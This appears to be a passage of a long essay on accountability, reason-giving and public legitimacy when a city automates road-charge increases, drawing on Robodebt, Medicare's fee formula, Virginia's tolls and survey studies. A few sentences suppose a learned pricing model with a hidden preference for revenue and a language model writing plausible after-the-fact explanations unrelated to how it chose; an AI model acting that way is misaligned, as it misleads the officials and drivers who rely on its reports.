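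Bovens says a forum can hold responsible the organisation, its head, any of its members, or each person according to what they did. The city can use three of these approaches for different purposes. The organisation should pay refunds, because drivers shouldn't have to wait while the city looks for a culprit. The head should explain publicly what happened. Discipline should depend on what each person did. Punishing any member for what the organisation did is hard to defend outside small bodies such as cabinets, and it would be unfair to a technician who had no say in the formula.

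In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the *responsibility gap*. A machine that keeps learning may do things that its makers and operators could neither predict nor control, so it seems unfair to blame them. A fixed formula creates no such gap, since anyone can work out beforehand what it will do. A learned model might raise the charge because of an odd pattern in the data that nobody expected. But the council knows this can happen, and it can decide in advance how large an unexpected change to allow. With a 5% step limit, the change is at most 20 cents.

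Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who is wrongly blamed in this way a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human closest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the system's maker. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and weak supervision of its drivers.

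The officer with a fourteen-day veto could end up in the same position. If she had only a few minutes and the system's own summary to go on, her failure to use the veto would be due much more to how the city designed her job than to her.

### Can whoever issued the mandate answer for everything?

One reply to all three problems is to hold the council answerable for everything the system does under its mandate, including what nobody foresaw. The council chose to automate the charge, it set the limits, and it can repeal them. Many legal systems similarly make employers pay for harm their employees cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Someone can therefore have a duty to explain and pay without being at fault.

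This works well for refunds, but it can leave the people who made the mistake with little reason to be careful. Aave's treasury compensated the borrowers without requiring the firm that ran the agent to repay the treasury. The city's contract should let the city recover refunds from the vendor when the vendor caused the error.

Accountability is harder to achieve when the model is secret. Suppose the vendor's model sets the charge at $4.10, although $3.90 would also have met the speed target, and the vendor refuses to explain the higher charge because the model is a trade secret. The council can accept responsibility and pay refunds, but it can't give the explanation that accountability requires.

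Houston's school district used a vendor's secret model to score its teachers. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, but neither they nor the district could check the calculations. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. He reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

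Drivers would have a weaker claim, because the road charge applies to everyone. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), the US Supreme Court refused property owners a hearing on an order that raised all of Denver's property valuations by 40%. It held that people who object to a general measure must rely on their political power over those who make it. The council should therefore write access to the model into its contract, because the courts might not require it. If no vendor will agree, the fixed formula is the better choice.

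Agencies can withhold information even when no vendor is involved. Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. One agency said it did not use AI without human oversight, yet its website calculated fees automatically. That statement could still be true if the fee calculator isn't AI. A disclosure rule limited to AI would then miss the calculator, as well as the road-charge formula. The commissioner recommended that agencies disclose every type of automated decision system, including simple calculators.

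### Robodebt

The best-known failure of accountability for an automated government rule is Robodebt, which the Australian government used from 2015 to recover supposedly overpaid benefits. The system spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year, but benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Robodebt would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. She would then appear to have hidden income while on benefits and would be told to repay money, although she had reported everything correctly.

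A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from the office of the Prime Minister of Australia, put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

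People challenged their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that numerous decisions at the first level of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal did not generally publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal them, so no higher ruling required it to stop. Each successful appeal cancelled one person's debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. The scheme lost its legal basis only in November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

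The inquiry also struggled to find out who had decided what. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* explains that direct evidence was so scarce that the commission had to rely on emails, briefs and other documents. In its later response, the Australian Government held the former ministers ultimately responsible, but accepted that the public service and institutional checks had also failed. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. But more staff applying the same unlawful rule would have reached many of the same wrong results.

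Robodebt shows that individual appeals may leave a faulty rule untouched. It can't show how often automated adjustment goes wrong, because it applied one rule to many cases and did not adjust its own settings. In the road-charge city, if a driver wins a refund because the formula is faulty, the refund should trigger a review of the formula. The reviewer should publish the decision, and the city should refund everyone affected by the same fault without waiting for them to complain.

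Robodebt put the burden of proof on individuals, who had to disprove debts with payslips that were sometimes years old. In a submission on the scheme, UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a research centre on law and technology, argued that the government should have to prove its case. The road-charge city has the sensor data, so it should have to show that a rise was correct.

The commission recommended a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and the release of business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also wanted the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, according to Hamilton's (2023) summary on the Australian parliament's website. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle, but by November 2026 it had not said when it would publish a draft law, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết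 định hành chính*. A bill from the independent member Kate Chaney, then before the lower house, would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and offer a review.

Australia repeated part of the mistake. In November 2025 it made it compulsory to use a tool that classifies how much support older people receive, and the trained assessors who collect the information can't override the result. By July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). The Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not. According to a critical opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of automated assessments could only order a new assessment, after which the system would decide again. Such a review may repeat the original error. The reviewer of a road charge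 should be able to set the correct charge herself, at least until the city has repaired the system.

### Does feedback make accountability impossible?

Some researchers think better reviews and audits can't settle who is responsible for what highly autonomous systems do. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a mathematical proof that, above a certain level of autonomy, no way of dividing responsibility between individuals can be satisfactory.

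They model people and AI agents as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one influences another. They calculate each AI agent's *compound autonomy* by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. *Executive autonomy* measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. *Epistemic autonomy* measures how much of what the agent believes is independent of the supervisor's beliefs. An agent with an executive autonomy of 0.6 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.9 has a compound autonomy of 0.54.

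They then set four conditions for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

- only those who helped cause the outcome can have a share;
- nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome;
- at least one share must be more than trivial;
- the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and Λ the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop. The four conditions contradict each other if

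```
Λ > 1 − 1/n
```

According to the proof, some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Their shares of responsibility can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). With three members and a Λ of 0.7, each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% is assigned to no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that an audit helps only if it makes the agents less autonomous.

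The theorem does not apply to their own government example, in which AI systems draft policies and summarise comments, and officials review the results. The systems get no feedback from the officials in the same decision cycle, so there is no loop. The researchers also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated networks, but describe this as a check of the model's internal consistency, not as evidence about real systems.

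The road charge contains a loop because the charge influences drivers, drivers determine the traffic speed, and the speed determines the next charge. The system acts only once a quarter, so the theorem applies to a series of rises over several years but not to a single rise. The smallest loop has two members, the system and one driver, so the threshold is 0.5.

With the fixed formula, compound autonomy is zero because the council has approved every charge the formula can produce. The value for a learned model is less clear because it depends on what counts as approval. If the council counts as approving any charge within the 5% limit, the model's executive autonomy is also zero. But if approval means the council would have chosen the charge itself, a model with a hidden preference for revenue might reach the 0.54 in the example. The two shares could then total at most 92%.

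Even then, the proof has two weaknesses that matter for the road charge. First, it assumes that people who don't know how the system works can't predict the outcome, but anyone who has read the mandate knows the next charge will be between $3.80 and $4.20, even if the model is secret. Second, it assumes that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome. The council is outside the loop, yet it affects every charge because it chose the target and the limits.

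The conditions are also stricter than those of ordinary law. An employer's liability doesn't depend on how well it could predict an employee's mistake. When several companies cause one indivisible harm, a court can often hold each of them liable for the full amount, so their shares don't have to add up to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this practice themselves and suggest assigning responsibility to groups above the threshold. Their theorem is therefore a weak argument against holding a council answerable for a system with tight limits. It is a stronger argument against letting several agents with broad powers react to one another, because nobody may be able to predict even roughly what will happen.

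### Giving reasons

A forum can judge a rise only if it knows the reasons for it. The EU treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, and for general measures a short account of the situation and the aim is usually enough. US federal agencies must explain their rules in more detail, and courts can set aside a rule as "arbitrary" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. A city's duty to give reasons depends on its national or state law.

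The city has to explain the rise and justify the formula behind it. It can explain the rise by saying that traffic averaged 18 km/h, the target starts at 20 km/h, and the mandate provides for a 5% rise. Justifying the formula includes saying why the target starts at 20 km/h and why nurses and bankers face the same rise. Only people can give that justification, and they should do so when they adopt the mandate.

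A single rise is harder to explain when a learned model chose it. Telling a driver that the model predicted the best result at $4.10 doesn't explain much. The city should at least be able to show which data the model used, which charges it considered and what it predicted for each. It should also generate this explanation when the change happens, because a language model could write a plausible one months later that had nothing to do with how the system chose the charge. US courts generally judge a federal agency's action on the reasons the agency gave at the time, a principle from the *Chenery* case of 1943.

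The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini has started a dispute about how much of rulemaking a machine can do. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that agencies must consider the relevant factors, respond to public comments and fully defend any model that informs a rule. He thinks an agency may fail in these duties if it merely proofreads what a language model has written. He acknowledges that this argument is untested, and as a lawyer at an advocacy group he is a party to the dispute. But the argument has some support in older law, since a federal appeals court in 1981 accepted a computer model in an air pollution case while insisting that the agency remain responsible for the policy.

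If courts accept Ascher's argument, a quick signature might satisfy the test in *Consumers' Research*, which concerned whether the agency had kept its power over a private company, yet still fail to meet the separate duty to give reasons.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has an AI tool that judges whether a public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Former officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with such tools, because agencies must show the reasoning behind their decisions and usually can't explain how the tools reach their conclusions. An agency can reduce the risk by having staff read a sample of the comments and compare their judgements with the tool's.

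Outsiders also need documents to challenge an agency. In September 2026 two groups appealed against the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to release its impact assessments for high-impact AI tools, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agency had classed only one tool in use, and one not yet deployed, as high-impact, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). To avoid such disputes, the road-charge mandate should list the documents that the city must publish without a request.

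### What a court could review

People can challenge the mandate by arguing that the council had no power to automate the charge or that its formula is unreasonable. This is the most effective challenge, since a win affects every later change. But in many legal systems, people have only weeks or months to challenge a decision, and the harm from a formula may take years to appear. US federal law allows more time. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit-card fees, because the six-year time limit started only when the rule first harmed the business.

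When someone challenges a single adjustment, the court decides whether the system followed the mandate. It can check whether the speed was really below 20 km/h and whether the rise stayed within 5%. These checks are simple with a good record, but few drivers would sue, because a 20-cent rise costs a daily driver $12.50 over a quarter, much less than an hour of a lawyer's time. The city therefore needs a free complaints procedure, and the auditor should be able to bring a case on behalf of all drivers.

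Courts are least prepared to review a series of small adjustments. Each rise that takes a charge from $4.00 to $6.00 might be lawful, and a driver's complaint might be that nobody ever decided on $6.00. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to review a federal land programme as a whole and told the challengers to contest specific actions. A cumulative limit helps because it requires the council to vote before the charge has moved too far, and a court can review that vote as a specific decision. The mandate could also give drivers an express right to challenge the total change since the last vote.

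### A minister's answer in Singapore

Singapore's road-charge increase of March 2026 is an example of political accountability when people still make each change. Rachel Ong, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would review the timing of the increase and why it was charging more when drivers already faced higher fuel costs.

Siow replied in writing on 7 April, two weeks after the increase took effect. He wrote that the charge was intended to manage congestion, and that speeds on stretches of three expressways had been persistently lower than optimal. The increase was meant to encourage drivers to travel at other times or use other routes.

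The exchange contains several of Bovens's elements. A named minister had to explain the increase, an elected member chose the question, and Parliament could pursue the matter if it was dissatisfied. But the short reply gave no measured speeds and did not mention petrol prices, so Parliament could not tell from it whether the government had considered them.

An automated system could have supplied the missing speeds immediately, but it could not have resolved Ong's main point. A formula that measures only speed ignores petrol prices by design, and somebody has to defend that choice or change it. If the road-charge city automates its increases, the head of transport should still have to answer questions like Ong's, and "the formula required it" should not count as a full answer.

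### What the record of each change should contain

So that nobody has to piece events together from emails, as the Robodebt inquiry did, the city should save a record automatically whenever the system changes the charge, and also when it decides to leave the charge alone:

| Entry | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| The clause of the mandate and the version of the rule or model | Whether the council approved the version in use |
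| The measurements, with any missing or corrected data | Whether traffic was really too slow |
| The charge that the rule proposed | Whether the calculation was right |
| The charge after the limits, and which limits applied | Whether a limit caused an unintended result |
| The results of the checks before release | Whether anybody ignored or switched off a warning |
| The effect on each group's bill | Who paid more |
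| The total change since the last approved charge | Whether small changes are adding up |
| Who was on duty and what they could see | Whether a person had a real chance to intervene |
| The explanation that the city published | Whether it matches the data |
| Later complaints, corrections and refunds | Whether the city put errors right |

The proposed charge and the final charge need separate entries because an error can arise between the two, as it did at Aave. The entry on what staff could see protects them from becoming a "moral crumple zone", meaning people who are blamed for a system's failure when they had little control over it.

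The city should store the records where neither the vendor nor the department can alter them unnoticed, and keep them at least as long as drivers can bring claims. It should publish the records, except for personal data and details that would help someone tamper with the sensors. A reviewer should be able to reproduce the charge by applying the recorded version of the rule to the recorded measurements. If she can't, the city should treat the change as unexplained and refund any increase.

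### Who does what

The mandate should give each duty to one party, so that nobody can assume that somebody else is taking care of it:

| Party | Duties | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature (the council) | Sets the target and limits, justifies them, votes on major changes and provides money for refunds | Voters and courts |
| Agency head | Decides whether the system runs, explains its changes in public and orders corrections | The council |
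| Operator (the staff who run the system) | Maintains the sensors, responds to warnings, keeps the records and pauses the system if necessary | The agency head |
| Vendor | Supplies the approved version, reports faults and planned changes, gives reviewers access and pays for errors it causes | The agency, under the contract |
| Auditor | Recalculates a sample of changes, looks for patterns across the series and publishes the findings | The council and the public |

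The council judges how the agency head runs the system, but it also wrote the mandate and may not want to hear that the mandate is the problem. The auditor should therefore have a fixed term, a budget that the council can't cut in response to a bad report, and the freedom to publish without the council's permission. The vendor must not choose or pay the auditor.

Suppose a sensor fault made traffic seem 2 km/h slower than it was, and the system wrongly raised the charge to $4.20 for three months. The city refunds all 60,000 drivers and tries to recover the money from the company that supplied the sensor. The agency head explains the error to the committee. The operator faces discipline only if there is a record that he saw a warning and did nothing. If the mandate did not require sensor tests, the council has to answer for that omission and correct it.

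## Whether the public has reason to accept the arrangement

Even if the city explained every rise in the road charge and refunded every mistake, a driver could still ask why she should accept a price that no person chose. Her question is about *legitimacy*, which means whether the people bound by a decision have reason to accept it.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) treats legality as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy. If the council acted within its powers but automated the charge at a late-night meeting that nobody had heard about, drivers would have good reason to object. Legitimacy also differs from popularity. Many people dislike a tax and still accept that an elected parliament may set it. And if most drivers voted to end the disability exemption, the popularity of that decision would give the 300 people who lost the exemption little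 reason to accept it.

Political scientists usually name three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from the public's say in a decision, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt and others added *throughput legitimacy*, which comes from a fair and open procedure. The road charge could have all three, since an elected council chose the target, anyone can check the formula, and the charge keeps traffic moving.

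Philosophers disagree about how much results and procedure each count. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher prefers a mixture. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that led to more accurate verdicts, while a respectful process could justify a disastrous decision if only procedure mattered. On the mixed view, smooth traffic can't fully make up for a target that officials chose in secret.

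### The case for a rule that adjusts itself

A published rule with limits restrains officials more than discretion does. An official who sets the charge by hand can raise it to fill a gap in the budget and blame congestion. Under the fixed formula, anyone with the speed data would notice an increase that congestion didn't justify. The council can still raise the charge for revenue, but it has to vote on it.

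Democracies have long used formulas to make some decisions. The US Congress used to vote on each increase in Social Security pensions, often shortly before an election. A 1972 law tied the increases to prices instead. Its formula contained a mistake that would have made future pensions grow too fast, and Congress corrected it in 1977. Few people would call these increases undemocratic just because Congress no longer votes on each one.

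When an independent central bank raises interest rates by a quarter point, it moves far more money between borrowers and savers than a 20-cent rise in a road charge takes from drivers. In the United Kingdom, the elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England decides on interest rates. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter to the finance minister.

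But the Bank's decisions come from a committee whose members publish their votes and answer questions in Parliament. The comparison therefore supports a learned model only if some official has to defend the model's choices in the same way. The pension formula is a better precedent for the city's fixed formula, because both leave nothing to judgement between votes. Neither precedent proves that delegation is right, and central bank independence has many critics, but they make it hard to argue that automatic adjustment is foreign to democracy.

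### Small changes have winners and losers

Suppose a rise from $4.00 to $4.20 saves every driver one minute a day. That minute is worth 50 cents to a driver who values her time at $30 an hour, so she gains 30 cents. It is worth 15 cents to a driver who values his time at $9 an hour, so he loses 5 cents. The system has met its target and has also moved some benefit from the second driver to the first.

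One reply is that the council accepted such effects when it adopted the mandate, and that the step limit keeps each of them small. A single 5% rise costs a daily driver at most $50 a year. This reply is convincing if the council saw an estimate of who would gain and lose, but much less convincing if it saw only a forecast of average speeds.

The target is also open to dispute. Traffic at 20 to 30 km/h suits people in cars and buses, but a resident might prefer fewer cars, whatever their speed, and a shopkeeper might prefer more customers. Publishing the formula doesn't settle this disagreement. Going back to having an official set the charge by hand wouldn't settle it either, because she would also be pursuing some aim and might never have to state it. The objection is therefore a reason for people to choose the target openly and review it from time to time, for example when the mandate expires,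 but not much of a reason to have them calculate each charge.

### The threat of algocracy

The most developed philosophical objection is that people cannot take part in decisions they cannot follow. Danaher calls a system of government *algocracy* if computer algorithms organise it and limit how people can take part. He adapts an argument about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out that if we judge decisions by their results, and some people know better than others how to get good results, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejected this, because people are owed reasons they can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts:

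1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. Relying on such systems therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions could also come to depend on systems that nobody can follow, after starting with simple ones.

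The first premise may demand too much. Few voters can explain how a central bank forecasts inflation, and most could not calculate their own pension. Danaher replies that knowing a system's general purpose isn't enough, because people should be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses. He sees our present dependence on experts as a compromise that we should overcome if we can. Hardly any modern government would meet the premise if it required every citizen to understand every decision, but it is reasonable if it means that anyone who wants to check a decision must be able to, with some help.

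Danaher supports the second premise with three reasons why algorithms are hard to follow. Companies and governments keep them secret, machine-learning systems often can't produce explanations of their outputs, and each algorithm interacts with many others. None of these reasons applies to the city's fixed formula, which fits into one sentence. Drivers would understand its increases better than Singapore's drivers could understand theirs from the minister's answer to Parliament, which contained no measured speeds. The first two reasons would apply to a secret learned model, however. And if the city adopted forty mandates, people might not be able to follow their combined effect, even if each used a simple formula.

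Even the fixed formula reduces participation. Nobody can speak at a hearing before the charge rises to $4.20, because the council held the hearing when it adopted the mandate. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* makes the related argument that the data smart environments and internet-connected devices gather on people have become too extensive, and are growing too quickly, for considered consent or resistance. A single charge that changes four times a year leaves room for both, provided people can reopen the mandate.

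Someone could object that the real threat comes from the people who program the system. Danaher answers that programmers may not understand their own systems either, and that rule by programmers would be another epistocracy. He has the same worry about human review, because if only specialists can understand an algorithm, the public has to trust them. That worry applies to the city's auditor too, but less so if a drivers' association can hire its own analyst and give her the same data. People would still depend on experts, but they could choose which ones and compare their answers.

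Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the algorithms that affect them. He doubts this would work, partly because large organisations hold the data and partly because other people would have to build the assistants. He adds that the best teams of human and computer chess players succeeded by deferring to the computer. The data problem mostly disappears if the city publishes its speed measurements, since an assistant could then recalculate the charge and its owner could check the arithmetic.

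He doesn't conclude that governments should give up such systems, which can produce better results and may be less biased than officials. His argument gives the public good reason to reject a secret model, but only weak reason to reject a published formula with a 5% cap.

### Would AI make agencies easier to scrutinise?

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful. In an essay on the future of bureaucracy, he argued that AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and remember, and make them easier for outsiders to examine. The economist James Broughel objects in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that Caputo assumes the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it used. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI may only help them write better justifications for decisions they have already made.

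Broughel's main example is public comment on proposed US regulations. Almost all of the 52 government offices in one official survey said comments had led to some substantive changes in their rules. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so an agency could infer from its quality that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. AI lets anyone produce such comments with little effort or expertise. Broughel compares the result with the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer low prices and owners of good cars stop selling. If agencies discount all comments, people with real knowledge may stop writing them. Fake comments were a problem even before language models could write them. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to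 repeal internet rules were fabricated.

In a reply published with Broughel's article, Caputo accepted that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thought AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly.

Caputo's argument is stronger for minor changes under a fixed formula, because the published reasoning is the real reasoning and outsiders can confirm this by using software to recalculate every charge. Broughel's objection is stronger when the council adopts the mandate or approves a major change. If officials want a faster traffic target because it would raise more money, they can have a language model write a long justification based on air quality. Another model could find errors in that justification, but it couldn't discover a motive that nobody wrote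 down. Neither writer tests his prediction, so their exchange shows where to look for problems but not how common they will be.

### What people accept in experiments

Surveys can't tell us whether people have reason to accept a system, but they can show which features people care about. In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 members of a German online panel to read about how the European Union divides its yearly budget. Some read that politicians decided, some that an AI system decided alone, and others that the AI made proposals which politicians then passed. The respondents rated the process on five-point scales. The table shows how far the average ratings differed from those for politicians alone:

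| What respondents rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| The public's say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the procedure | −0.35 | no clear difference |
| Likelihood of reaching the goals | −0.22 | no clear difference |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | no clear difference |

AI deciding alone scored lowest on results too, although the researchers had expected people to credit AI with better results. Respondents also rated politicians poorly, giving them only 1.90 out of 5 for how much say the public has.

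The study gives reason not to let AI make large decisions alone, but it is weaker evidence about minor changes. Respondents were told that the AI would use all available data to get the best result, but not what "best" meant, and the description included no published formula or step limit. The decision in the study, how to divide the EU's budget, was also a major one. The panel wasn't representative of Germans, and nobody had proposed such a system.

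Other surveys find that people prefer AI as an assistant. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, in *Democracy by Algorithm*, surveyed 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, more people supported AI that helps members of parliament than AI that replaces them in making decisions, and British respondents were especially opposed to replacement. Raviv (2025), in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, found that Americans were more willing to accept algorithms that assist with decisions.

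Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, tested a more realistic choice. In 2022 they asked 1,205 Germans about finding sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites, using data that included local acceptance, and in the other, a citizens' council did. A regional authority made the final decision in both. Respondents rated the public's say 0.23 points higher with the citizens' council, but their ratings of the procedure's fairness, the expected results and their acceptance of the decision did not detectably differ. Half of the respondents also read a minister's statement that presented energy as a matter of national security, which made no detectable difference either.

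The experiment can't isolate the effect of AI, as Lünich and colleagues acknowledge, because one version had a citizens' council and the other had AI. The small gain from the citizens' council is perhaps more surprising. A city that sets one up shouldn't expect it to win over opponents by itself.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied how people respond when they learn about the drawbacks of AI in government. They showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax administration, welfare approvals and bail decisions. Average trust in government was 3.71 when the text described the benefits of AI, compared with 3.21 when it described human officials. But the sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

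Some participants also read that the government would become dependent on the AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it worked. Each of these warnings raised their sense of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered their trust below the level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the government to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure-by-success" because a system that works well may spread until people notice what they have lost.

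These tasks apply rules to individual cases, so the results may not carry over to a system that changes a rule. A city can reduce the problems raised in the three warnings by keeping staff who can calculate the charge, offering a proper review and publishing the formula. The experiment didn't test whether hearing about these safeguards would restore people's trust.

The city shouldn't assume that drivers will accept the system just because they get used to it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv followed more than 1,500 American workers after either an algorithm or a human manager had assigned them a task. Having an algorithm as a boss had little effect on whether they supported AI in public policy, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use* (2026). Reading factual information about AI did change their views, even when it contradicted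 their earlier beliefs. The experience was brief, though, and years of paying an automated charge might affect people more.

### What politicians did when the formula hurt

Schemes already tried give stronger evidence than surveys, because people lose money under them. In 1997, the US Congress adopted a formula to control payments to doctors under Medicare, the health insurance programme for older and disabled people. If total spending on doctors' services rose above a target linked to economic growth, the formula reduced the next update to their fees by up to 7 percentage points.

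Fees fell by 4.8% in 2002. Doctors protested, politicians feared that doctors would turn Medicare patients away, and Congress blocked every later cut, passing 17 overrides between 2003 and 2014. Most of the later overrides were temporary, and when one ended, the law calculated fees as if it had never happened, so the blocked cuts accumulated despite the annual limit. By spring 2015, doctors faced a cut of about 21%, and Congress repealed the formula by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

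The formula's basic fault was that it cut all doctors' fees when total spending was too high, so a doctor who ordered fewer tests saved the programme money but faced the same cut as everyone else. Its replacement set small fixed increases at first and then none from 2020 to 2025, even though doctors' costs kept rising.

Sweden changed its pension formula but kept using it. Each year, the pension agency compares the public pension system's assets with its obligations. If the assets fall short, pensions grow more slowly or shrink until assets and obligations balance again. After the 2008 financial crisis, the assets covered 96.7% of the obligations, and pensions were due to fall by about 4.5% in 2010, an election year.

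In 2009, parliament changed the calculation to use a three-year average of the value of the system's reserve funds. This raised the figure to 98.3%, and pensions fell by 3.0% in 2010 and a further 4.3% in 2011. The government also cut taxes for pensioners, which made up for part of the loss. An amendment in force since 2017 lets only a third of any shortfall affect pensions in a single year.

In Virginia, the trouble came from having no maximum toll. In December 2017, the state began letting people drive alone on a stretch of Interstate 66 near Washington at rush hour if they paid a toll. Software changed the toll every six minutes to keep traffic above 45 miles per hour. The toll for the ten-mile trip reached $34.50 on the first morning and $40 the next day, although the state had earlier estimated that a typical toll would be below $10.

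Commuters were furious, and legislators demanded a cap or a suspension. State officials replied that people who shared a car still travelled free and that traffic was moving well. The system was working by its own measure. But the state had also lengthened the restricted hours and ended an exemption for hybrid cars, so some people who had driven free the week before now saw a $40 charge on a sign. They were reacting partly to these major changes, which humans had made, and partly to a price nobody had prepared them for.

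### When an override corrects a rule and when it defeats it

Congress's 17 overrides defeated the purpose of having a rule, although each was democratic in the sense that elected representatives voted for it. Congress kept a formula that it had no intention of following, and official budget forecasts still included savings that never arrived. The repeal was a much better democratic correction, because Congress openly admitted that the rule was wrong and replaced it.

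Sweden's amendment is harder to judge, but it is closer to a correction than an escape from the rule. The new average applies in good years as well as bad ones, so it also delays the benefit when the funds recover. Pensions still fell in an election year, and by more the year after. However, Parliament changed the formula just as it was about to hurt voters, and politicians who soften a rule whenever it hurts may end up with one that no longer works.

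A useful test of an override is whether its supporters would accept the same change to the rule if it worked against them. If the council cancels a rise because petrol prices have doubled, it should be willing to add petrol prices to the formula, so that the charge rises sooner when they fall. Overrides also tend to favour organised groups. Doctors could lobby Congress more easily than the taxpayers who paid them, and drivers facing a higher charge will probably complain more loudly than bus passengers who would have had a faster journey.

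The road-charge council should be able to cancel a change, but the mandate should prevent a build-up like Medicare's. If the council blocked two 5% rises and the formula still counted both, the charge would jump from $4.00 to $4.41 when the second override ended, a rise of about 10%, or twice the step limit. The formula should restart from the charge drivers are paying. If the council cancels two changes in a row, it should have to vote on the formula itself.

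### Giving the public a say

People can't take part in every adjustment, so their best opportunity to take part is in choosing the target, which they can judge without understanding the clipping formula. The city could ask them to choose between a slower target with an expected charge of $3 and a faster one with an expected charge of $5, and show how each would affect bus times and different groups of drivers.

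Deciding who gets a vote is difficult. Stockholm tried a congestion charge for seven months in 2006 and then held a referendum. A narrow majority in the city voted to keep it, but most of the neighbouring municipalities that held their own votes rejected it. The national government brought the charge back in 2007. Commuters who pay a charge often live outside the city that sets it, so the road-charge council should at least consult them and publish their answers separately.

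A randomly selected citizens' panel suits the renewal of the mandate better than the quarterly changes. Its members would have several days to question the auditor and the vendor, and the council would have to respond to their recommendations. But a small panel can miss the people with the most to lose. The 300 drivers with a disability exemption make up roughly 0.5% of the city's drivers, so a random panel of 40 drivers would have only about an 18% chance of including any of them. The city should reserve places for such groups or have the panel hear from them directly.

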